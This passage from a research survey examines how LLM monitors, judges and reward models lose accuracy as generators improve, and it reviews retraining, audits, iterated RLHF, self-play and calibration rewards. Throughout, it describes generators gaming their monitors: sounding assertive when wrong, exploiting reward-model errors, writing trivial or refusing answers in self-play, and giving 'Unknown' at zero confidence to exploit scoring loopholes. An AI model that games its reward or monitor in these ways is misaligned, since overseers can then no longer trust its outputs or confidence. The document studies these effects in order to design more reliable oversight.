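The false-positive rate nearly doubles and the AUC drops, although the monitor treats every kind of answer exactly as before. This happens because the monitor was good at catching slips, and the generator now makes few of them. Users are better off, since fewer wrong answers get through. If the generator were gaming the monitor, the acceptance rate would rise within a given type of error, so a developer can tell the two cases apart by labelling wrong answers by type.

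### Judges on newer generators

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured ageing in judges that compare answers. Each judge read a competition maths problem with one right and one wrong answer from the same generator and had to pick the right one. It got credit only if it picked correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The older generators, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, while the newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, solved 42% to 50%.

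The table shows accuracy on unseen maths questions for judges trained with a combination of example judgements and DPO.

| Judge | Untrained: older → newer answers | Trained on older answers: older → newer answers | Trained on newer answers: newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% → 27.8% | 58.5% → 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% → 29.1% | 56.7% → 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% → 38.0% | 71.4% → 65.2% | 71.1% |

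On newer answers, trained judges lost 3.6 points and untrained judges lost 3.5, averaged over all three training methods. Singh and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to keep up with newer generators. But judge training can't have made the untrained judges out of date, so much of the drop probably means that a newer generator's right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart.

Comparing judges on the same answers gives better evidence of ageing. Judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on newer answers than judges trained on older ones (4.1 points on average), but 1.1 points less accurate on older answers on average. So the judges had specialised somewhat in the generators they learned from. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that depends more on knowledge, moving to newer generators lowered the judges' accuracy by less than 2 points.

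Switching to new questions can lower a monitor's score more than switching to new generators. Mistral-24B, trained with DPO on older answers, scored 76.6% on fresh answers to questions from its training set and 68.6% on fresh answers to other questions. Its score fell another 3.2 points on answers from the newer generators.

Updating an old judge was less effective than training a new one. After one extra training pass on newer answers, the Llama judge recovered about half of the advantage that a judge trained from scratch on those answers had on unseen questions. The Mistral-24B judge recovered about a sixth, and the Ministral judge none. These tests measured only how well judges choose between two answers. They did not measure calibration, which was the weak point when Hayes and colleagues moved their monitors to unseen generators.

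### What a monitor can still predict after a shift

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) directly compares trained and untrained signals. Its predictors use a model's output probabilities or internal activations, so they aren't text-only monitors, and the shift was to another programming language or benchmark, not to a newer generator.

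A probe trained to predict whether Qwen3-Coder's programs were correct had an AUC of 0.88 in the programming language it was trained on and 0.79 in others. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.69. The probability each model gave to "yes" when asked if its program was correct was a weaker predictor in the training language, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70. But these AUCs fell by less than 0.01 in other languages, so the probe lost its advantage for gpt-oss-20b.

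Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict was right. To find the small part of the internal state that controls the verdict, they copied parts of the state from one input to another and checked whether the verdict changed. With Qwen3-Coder, the score of a probe on this part fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 when the language changed, while an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. With gpt-oss, probing this part gave no consistent advantage, and neither probe transferred reliably between benchmarks.

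Much of what the program-correctness predictors retained after a change of language was knowledge of which problems are hard. Their AUCs were 0.67 to 0.81 across all problems, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Relying on this knowledge is risky for an ageing monitor, because a better generator solves problems that the old one couldn't. For example, a monitor that has learned that the old generator fails at geometry will reject good geometry answers from the new one.

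### Narrower answers

Reinforcement learning also makes a generator's answers more alike. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a reward model's scores. With every pass through the data, the model's probabilities for the first word or word fragment became less spread out, as measured by entropy. Complete answers became more similar in meaning and style.

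Tomihari attributes this to how the model represents text internally. The representations of different inputs tend to point in similar directions, so rewarding a word in one context also makes it more likely in others. The rewarded words come from the model's own output and are mostly words it already favoured, so training strengthens its existing preferences.

The experiment didn't include a monitor, but we can work out how one would be affected. If a generator used to hedge on some answers and now rarely does, a monitor that relied on hedges has less evidence to use, even though the monitor's score never rewarded assertiveness. Monitors that measure agreement between repeated answers can also be affected. Suppose a generator gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, so two attempts agree 52% of the time. If training sharpens the split to 90% and 10%, they agree 82% of the time.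 The extra agreement justifies more confidence only if the favoured answer is right.

### Four rounds of retraining

The obvious remedy is to retrain the monitor on labelled answers from the new generator. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with reward models, which the developer also used to train the generator. The experiment therefore covers gaming as well as ageing. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

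A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. In each of four rounds, the 410-million-parameter generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model labelled the better answer in each pair. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from these labels, and then the generator trained on the small model's score for 6,000 steps. Most setups had eight repeat runs.

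Retraining helped. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the generator moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round started from the original generator. But the gains shrank each round and levelled off after the third for most methods. A small gap between the reward model's score and the true score remained after the fourth round.

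Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest 1,000. This could be because old answers contain useful information or because there are more labels. They also tried a sample from all rounds, equal in size to a single round, and it did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. So in this experiment the number of labels seems to have mattered more than their age.

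The choice of starting generator also mattered. Continuing from the previous round's generator was the least reliable option. After that generator overoptimised in the second round, its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with a newly trained reward model. Its answers had become so uniform that reinforcement learning had little variation to work with. Resetting to the original generator avoided this problem but discarded whatever the generator had learned.

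Averaging several reward models, by contrast, added little at the smaller size, but with 160 million parameters, by the fourth round it worked nearly as well as pooling all the labels.

Wolf and colleagues connect their loop to performative prediction, but note that performative prediction's convergence theorem generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can change the trained generator a lot. Levelling off after three rounds in this setup therefore doesn't guarantee a stable point.

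### How answers steer the next reward model

When a developer retrains on a generator's answers, the generator partly chooses its own future reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate this effect. Suppose the reward model always adapts fully to the generator's current answers. The gradient of the generator's eventual reward then has two parts:

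- the ordinary gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed
- a steering term, which accounts for how a change in the answers changes the retrained reward model, and how that changes the scores.

Standard training uses only the ordinary gradient. Including the steering term is equivalent to replacing the reward for answer y to question x with

score(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is the influence of the answer, meaning how far and in what direction the reward model's parameters would move if this answer had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector ḡ describes how the average score changes with those parameters.

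Calculating the influence exactly requires inverting an enormous matrix, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation that considers only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score. With squared error and a weight γ, the reward becomes

score + γ · (true value − score) · s,

where s measures how easily the score moves. Take γ = 0.5 and s = 1. An overrated answer with a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.2 gets 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. An underrated answer with a score of 0.6 and a true value of 0.8 gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70. Standard training prefers the overrated answer, and the corrected reward prefers the better one.

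The difficulty is plain from the formula, since a developer who knew the true value could use it as the reward. The paper's practical version replaces the unknown error with an estimate from the last two versions of the reward model. In the simplest case, it adds a multiple of

(current score) − (score from the previous version).

If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated and may still be.

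They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, with another copy of the model supplying the "true" preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained generators' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The version with access to the true preferences beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version won 55% (242 to 201, with 374 ties). This advantage is small, and the comparisons measure Qwen's preference, not accuracy.

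The paper calls the failure of standard training "alignment collapse", in which the generator exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In simulations with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model helped even without the correction. Wolf and colleagues' gains from ordinary retraining also suggest that collapse isn't inevitable.

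### Who leads depends on who updates faster

Gauthier and colleagues reverse the roles of strategic classification, with the generator leading and the reward model following. Either order can be right, depending on how often the developer refits the monitor. If the developer freezes the monitor for thousands of training steps, the generator has time to adapt fully, so the monitor leads. If the developer refits the monitor every few steps, the monitor adapts to the generator's current behavior, so the generator leads.

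Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues made this argument in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021). They showed that a decision-maker that updates faster than the people it classifies becomes the follower, and that in some standard settings both sides do better when the decision-maker follows.

The tone example shows why refitting the monitor as the generator changes can help. Against a fixed monitor, the generator raises its average score from 0.6 to 0.8 by making every answer assertive. If the developer refits the monitor immediately, the average returns to 0.6, because a calibrated monitor's average score always equals the generator's accuracy. A generator that took the refit into account could raise its average only by answering correctly more often.

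How the developer uses the score determines whether a generator still gains from making its guesses sound like its good answers once the monitor is refitted. Suppose the developer rewards answers that pass a cutoff of 0.5. With its original mix of tones, the generator gets 60% of its answers accepted. If every answer is assertive, they all score 0.6 after refitting and they all pass, so the generator earns more reward even after the refit.

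Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't account for future refits of the monitor. At each step, assertive answers still score higher than hedged ones, so training without a KL penalty keeps removing hedges even if the developer refits the monitor after every step. Frequent refitting therefore keeps the average score accurate but doesn't preserve the monitor's ranking of answers. To preserve the ranking, the developer also has to change the generator's reward or limit how much training can change the generator.

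If the monitor is retrained infrequently, it has to stay reliable through a whole training run, so it matters more to choose one based on how the generator is likely to adapt to it.

### Training both sides together

A developer can also train a generator to produce difficult examples for the monitor. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They alternated between training a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct and training larger models, called provers, against it. "Helpful" provers earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People checking solutions under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful provers' solutions but less accurate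 on the sneaky provers'.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to train a detector of claims that a given document doesn't support. The detector first learns from human-labelled examples. A generator, which starts as the same base model, then learns to write unsupported answers that are hard to detect. The detector trains on a mix of those answers and faithful ones, and the cycle repeats.

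To set the generator's reward, the developer runs the detector ten times on each answer. If the detector catches the answer in a fraction r of the attempts, the reward is 1 − r, so an answer caught once gets 0.9 and one caught five times gets 0.5. The exception is an answer the detector never catches, which gets 0. This keeps the generator from writing examples that the detector has no chance of learning from.

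The generator can easily game this reward by writing an answer that the document fully supports. The detector will usually, and correctly, classify the answer as faithful. But the system has labelled the answer a hallucination, so it rewards the generator for deceiving the detector and then adds the wrong label to the detector's training data.

Yang and colleagues therefore reward a response only if it lacks the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. The generator got around this too by refusing to answer or writing something trivial, so they added a penalty of 1 for such responses.

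They report that small detectors trained this way matched or outperformed much larger models on two benchmarks. The loop needs human labels at the start and questions with known answers afterwards, although they describe it as working without external supervision. The training may also not cover the mistakes users see, which all come from a generator set up to answer correctly and may differ from those of a generator set up to answer wrongly.

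### A perfect detector that fails its audit

Developers often break correctness into parts and use a separate detector for each, such as one for facts and one for calculations. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that such a detector can appear to fail because the generator has improved.

Suppose an answer succeeds only if it has two properties, such as the required format and the correct result. A detector checks the format, and an auditor measures how well its scores separate successful answers from failed ones. Let q be the share of failures that already have the right format. The AUC is then

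AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross,

where A_own is the AUC against failures with the wrong format and A_cross is the AUC against failures that have the right format but the wrong result. A perfect format detector always ranks a success above an answer with the wrong format, so A_own = 1. It gives the same score to every answer with the right format, so those comparisons are ties and A_cross = 1/2. This gives

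AUC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

In an experiment with school maths problems, training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98% and the success rate from 30% to 65%. As a result, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The real detector's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to the fall from 0.92 to 0.52 expected of a perfect detector. Its AUC against answers in the wrong format was still above 0.99. As in the example with arithmetic slips, the errors that the detector can catch became rarer, but here they nearly vanished.

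At this point, the audit provides no information about the detector. With q = 0.96, a perfect detector would get an AUC of 0.52, but so would a detector that ranked every wrongly formatted answer above every success, if its A_cross were 0.54.

The audit can even prefer the worse of two detectors. In another experiment, the generator designed engines that had to be feasible and also meet a requirement on mass. A trained feasibility detector had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519, because its scores happened to contain a little information about mass. For a perfect detector the values are 1 and 0.5. The trained detector wins the audit whenever

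q > 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.019) ≈ 0.64.

The actual value of q was 0.97, so the trained detector scored 0.532 in the audit and the perfect one scored 0.515. A developer who chooses detectors by this measure will gradually end up with ones that predict overall success rather than the property they are meant to detect.

### How retraining can damage a good detector

A developer who sees the AUC fall to 0.52 is likely to retrain the detector. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the effect of retraining, using generators that proposed signal-processing pipelines for heart recordings. The detector checked whether a pipeline fitted a device's limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. After the generators had trained, almost none of the failures broke these limits. The researchers retrained two kinds of detector, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, and measured how well each recognised violations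 among the original generator's pipelines.

| Data used for retraining | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New pipelines, labelled by overall success | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| New pipelines, labelled by whether they fit the limits | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus an equal number of old pipelines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

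Retraining on overall success harmed the detector most, because it trained the detector to predict something other than the device limits. When a system used these detectors to choose among 16 pipelines, it chose one that broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often.

Correct labels weren't always enough. If nearly every new pipeline fits the limits, the rule "everything fits" describes the data almost as well as the true rule, and a detector may learn either. Adding old failures prevented the damage in all four cases because they contradict "everything fits".

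The researchers recorded six predictions before the experiment, and five held. They had wrongly predicted that retraining on overall success would clearly improve the audit score for Phi. So retraining damaged the detector without reliably improving even the audit score that had prompted it.

A test on text supported the same conclusion. A small classifier trained to recognise comments without annoyance had an AUC of 0.545 when its training data contained only eight annoyed comments. Adding 80 random comments raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain a monitor the size of a language model, which might forget less because it already has a good deal of general knowledge.

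Old answers mattered more in their result than in the iterated RLHF experiment. The two findings are compatible because Wolf and colleagues' generator still made many mistakes in each round, so the reward model could learn from new data what bad answers looked like.

Keeping old failures in the training data affects the detector's calibration. In the maths experiment, 98% of new answers and 42% of old ones had the right format, so 70% of an equal mixture would. A detector trained on that mixture will tend to give new answers probabilities that are too low when it is unsure. The developer can correct this by recalibrating on new answers alone after retraining.

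### What the labels cost

To audit a detector directly, the developer needs failures that lack its property, and these become rarer as the generator improves. In the heart-recording data, about 20 such failures were enough to estimate A_own with a typical error of 0.05. Finding 20 means labelling about 24 failures when q is 0.16, but about 500 when q is 0.96. Under the paper's worst-case guarantee, an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 440 such failures, which means labelling 11,000 failures when q is 0.96.

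Stored failures avoid this cost. The auditor builds two test sets with different values of q and solves for A_own. If the AUC is 0.90 at q = 0.2 and 0.60 at q = 0.8, then

A_own = (0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.60) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.

The precision no longer depends on how rare these failures have become. But the method assumes that the new generator's failures resemble the stored ones. In one case where they didn't, the estimate was off by 0.10.

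The other schemes differ widely in how many labels they need and where the labels come from.

| Scheme | Labels in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Training a judge on newer generators (Singh and colleagues) | 70,000 pairs for maths and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro, from answer keys |
| Iterated RLHF (Wolf and colleagues) | 1,000 comparisons per round; pooling reuses the old ones |
| Steering correction with true preferences (Gauthier and colleagues) | A preference for each of eight candidate answers per prompt, as well as the labels for retraining |
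| Steering correction from successive reward models (Gauthier and colleagues) | Only the labels for retraining |
| Self-play (Yang and colleagues) | Human labels at the start, then questions with known answers |
| Retraining with old failures (Cieślak and Łubiński) | Labels for the detector's own property on new answers; stored labels for old ones |

Frequent refitting is the most expensive option if people supply the labels. Refitting every 100 steps of a 6,000-step run, with 1,000 labels each time, takes 60,000 labels, compared with 1,000 for a single refit at the end. An answer key would make those labels almost free, but a developer who had one for the training questions could reward correct answers directly and keep the monitor's score out of training.

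## Rewarding accurate confidence instead of high confidence

Retraining and auditing can repair a monitor after the generator changes, but they don't change the generator's reward. In the tone example, training made every answer assertive because a higher score always received more reward, whether the answer was right or wrong. Developers could instead reward the generator when the reader's confidence is accurate. A wrong answer would then receive more reward if it were hedged, so training would tend to preserve the hedges.

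### When both sides gain from correct predictions

In the usual model of strategic classification, people want a favourable decision, such as an approved loan. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) studies people who want a correct prediction instead. For example, a shopper gains nothing when a website recommends a coat they will dislike.

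In one of their models, each person privately estimates the correct label and is wrong with probability ε. People change their features, at a cost, if this makes the classifier agree with their estimate. Incentives are aligned if some classifier makes no more errors on the changed features than the best classifier makes on the original ones.

For a monitor that accepts or rejects answers, the private estimate is the generator's own information about whether its answer is right, and the feature it can change is the wording. Wherever rewording can change the verdict, the verdict ends up matching the generator's estimate. The monitor's error rate is therefore

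(share of answers it misjudges whatever the wording) + ε × (share whose verdict depends on the wording).

Suppose the best monitor misjudges 15% of answers when the generator doesn't adapt to it. When the generator does adapt, suppose rewording can change the verdict on 60% of answers, and the monitor misjudges 5% of the other 40%. If the generator's own estimate is wrong for 10% of the answers where rewording can change the verdict, the overall error rate is 2% + 6% = 8%, so adapting helps. If the estimate is wrong for 25% of them, the error rate is 2% + 15% = 17%, and the monitor would do better with a generator that didn't adapt.

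Rewarding accurate confidence could help most where the text lacks the information a monitor needs. A monitor that reads only the text cannot tell whether "I ran the tests" is true, but the agent that wrote it may have a record of what it ran. If the agent's reward depends on accurate confidence, training can teach it to include that information in the text.

A system also has no reason to keep its model secret when its incentives align with those of the people responding to it. Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that such a system should publish its model so that people can respond effectively. In their simulations of shoppers choosing coats, predictions were most accurate when the shoppers used the same error measure as the system.

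### A reward for honest probabilities

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what actually happened. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared error (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected squared error is

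p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. But the second term is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a generator could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

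reward = c − (q − c)².

The expected reward is then

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The reward therefore encourages both accuracy and honesty. A generator that honestly reports its chance p of being right receives p² on average. With a 60% chance of being right, it averages 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. If it switches to an answer with an 80% chance and reports that honestly, its average reward rises to 0.64.

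A finished answer is either right or wrong, so p here describes the generator's uncertainty. It is the share of right answers among those the generator can't tell apart.

### Why some proper scoring rules reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives a reward of 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, so the generator would earn more by replacing it with an answer that is certain to be wrong.

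The table shows the expected reward for honest confidence under several rules. Where that reward is negative, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns more.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.30 |
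| Squared error alone | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Suppose a right answer earns λ before the confidence penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that a model always gains by answering more accurately if, at every confidence level, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most λ. For squared error, the difference at stated confidence p is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic penalty, the difference is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is enough.

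In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators exploit these loopholes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, after randomly removing some paragraphs. They also trained it on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

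| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

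As the theory predicts, doubling the squared error did proportionally more damage on hard questions, where honest answers earn the least reward. Some trained generators replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the loophole doesn't always matter in practice. On BigMath, an easier set of maths problems, the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on easy problems and 4.8 on hard ones.

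Multiplying the logarithmic penalty by about 0.19 also worked. This closes the loophole for every p above 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only reward.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 80%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.039 and stating 70% lowers it by 0.019, whereas squared error penalises both equally. This would suit a developer who worries more about accepting wrong answers than about rejecting right ones. Although this reward has the right optimum and no loophole, it can still be hard to train on. Training with it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward.

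### Stated confidence against a separate monitor

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a confidence score. For comparison, they trained another copy with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. They also trained a text-only monitor, a separate Qwen2.5-7B that predicted from the question and the response whether the comparison copy was right.

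| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUC, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, scored by the monitor | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

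Ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration, as the paper's abstract reports, but only on the tasks other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell, largely because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The generator's stated confidence didn't help to rank its answers on HotpotQA or on the other tasks.

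On new tasks, RLCR was clearly better than the monitor at ranking answers and slightly better calibrated, though the comparison isn't exact because the monitor scored a different generator's answers. When both were trained on maths instead, the monitor ranked answers to maths problems better than RLCR did, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67, and both had a calibration error of 0.10. A short warm-up on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUC to 0.78, but it lowered accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, below the 47.8% measured before training.

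Most of RLCR's calibration gain came from the reward rather than from the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the generator trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the instruction from the RLCR generator raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Even after RLCR, the generator was often overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to questions that have only one right answer, then added up the confidence in each distinct answer. The total should be at most 100%, but it was often higher on datasets other than HotpotQA.

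### Including a reader in the training

Readers judge a model's confidence by its tone and detail as well as by any number it states, so a developer may want to base the reward on how accurate the reader's confidence in the answer is.

A monitor's score can stand in for a reader's confidence. In the tone example, the monitor gives assertive answers 0.8 and hedged ones 0.3. Suppose the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the monitor's score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is 1.6p − 0.64 with assertive wording and 0.6p − 0.09 with hedged wording. Assertive wording is better only if p is above 0.55. The generator therefore gets a higher reward by staying assertive on the answers it gets right 80% of the time and hedged on those it gets right 30% of the time. The monitor stays calibrated and keeps its AUC of 0.75.

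The correctness term is essential here too, because with squared error alone, a hedged answer that is certain to be wrong would score higher (−0.09) than an assertive answer with an 80% chance of being right (−0.16).

In 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *LACIE*, trained models in a similar way with DPO. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each trivia question, and a listener model accepted or rejected each one. The researchers removed the answer itself before the listener read the response, so the listener had to rely mainly on wording. They then compared responses in this order of preference:

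- best, and equally good: a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects
- next: a right answer that it rejects
- worst: a wrong answer that it accepts.

This elicits a verdict rather than a probability. Suppose accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one is worth 1, rejecting a right answer is worth 0.5, and accepting a wrong one is worth 0. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p on average if accepted and 1 − 0.5p if rejected, so the speaker should sound confident only when p is above two-thirds. It should sound convincing whether it is 70% or 99% sure.

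For Mistral-7B, the listener's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 after training on correctness alone. The effect also held for people, who accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model and 32 from the original, but almost the same number of right ones (30 and 31). The test with people was small, with five participants and fewer than 80 answers from each model.

The trained model also declined to answer 25% of questions, compared with 1% before training. On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55 while its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Some of the improvement in truthfulness therefore probably came from saying less.

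In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) evaluate long answers by testing the reader's forecasts instead of the text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its answers let a reader make calibrated forecasts on related questions. For example, a paragraph about the Loire might include "I'm about 70% sure that it rises in the Massif Central". A reader then gives a probability for each possible answer to a question about where the river rises, and a proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the truth. The developer therefore doesn't need to decide how much confidence each phrase expresses.

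Later work has mostly gone back to explicit numbers. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) had models split long answers into separate claims and state a confidence for each, so that the system could leave out doubtful claims.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Liu and Wang first tried rewarding correct claims and accurate confidence together. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9, although only 82% to 84% of the claims were correct. They attribute this partly to the growing share of correct claims and partly to a weak training signal.

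The arithmetic supports the second explanation. A model that states 95% confidence when 84% of such claims are right loses only 0.11², or about 0.012, in expected reward per claim. Replacing a wrong claim stated at 95% with a right one at the same confidence gains about 1.9 under their combined reward. Differences in correctness therefore affect the reward far more than differences in calibration.

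They got better results by training in stages. First they corrected the confidences in a response without changing its claims, and used DPO to make the corrected version more likely than the original. Then they trained the claims for accuracy without updating the parts that express confidence. On the FactBench test, staged training raised the AUC to 0.667, compared with 0.621 for the best combined version. Accuracy and calibration error were nearly the same for both.

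Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a mathematical reason for separating the two. A generator can lower its average confidence by stating lower numbers or by writing fewer of the answers that come with high confidence. If those answers are more often right, writing fewer of them lowers accuracy. They prove that when such a generator is overconfident, the gradient for better calibration points partly against the gradient for better accuracy. This conflict concerns the steps of training, so it is compatible with the result that honest reporting earns p², which concerns the behaviour that earns most in the end.

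A method called DCPO uses one reward for the words of the reasoning and answer and another for the confidence. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 32.8% after RLCR and 41.6% after DCPO. RLCR's loss was much smaller across five sets of maths problems, where accuracy averaged 57.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.5% after RLCR. RLCR beat ordinary reinforcement learning on three of the five. DCPO averaged 60.8%, with a calibration error of 0.13 against 0.14 for RLCR.

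DCPO's confidence reward is based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. When the target is simply right or wrong, this isn't a proper scoring rule, because stating the true probability doesn't always give the lowest expected error. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing into the target the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. That share also estimates the chance of a right answer more reliably than a single result does.

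Training the confidence separately from the answer also removes the incentive to write answers that are certain to be wrong. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic reward and added a small bonus for right answers to discourage this. The bonus was worth at most about 0.86 in the units of the earlier table, where even a bonus of 1 was too small to remove the incentive. But *Rewarding Doubt* generated each answer first and trained only the confidence that followed, so the reward didn't directly encourage the model to change its answer.

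### The missing labels

The main objection to all of these methods is that they require someone to know which answers are right. Developers want monitors mostly for questions where nobody knows that in advance.

The labels may be needed only during training, because a generator could learn to report its confidence honestly on labelled questions and continue to do so on others. The case for these rewards then depends on whether this honesty carries over to new questions, and the evidence is mixed. RLCR reduced the calibration error on six new tasks from 0.40 to 0.21, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a probability shown to users.

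In another experiment, the improvement in calibration didn't transfer to a new task. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state its uncertainty about fixed answers to trivia questions, rewarding low squared error. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.16 on trivia, but was 0.33 on GSM8K maths problems, compared with 0.32 before training. The AUC on those problems rose from 0.54 to 0.67, so the model got better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, without giving accurate probabilities. The experiment tested only one model on one new task and, unlike RLCR, didn't train the answers themselves.

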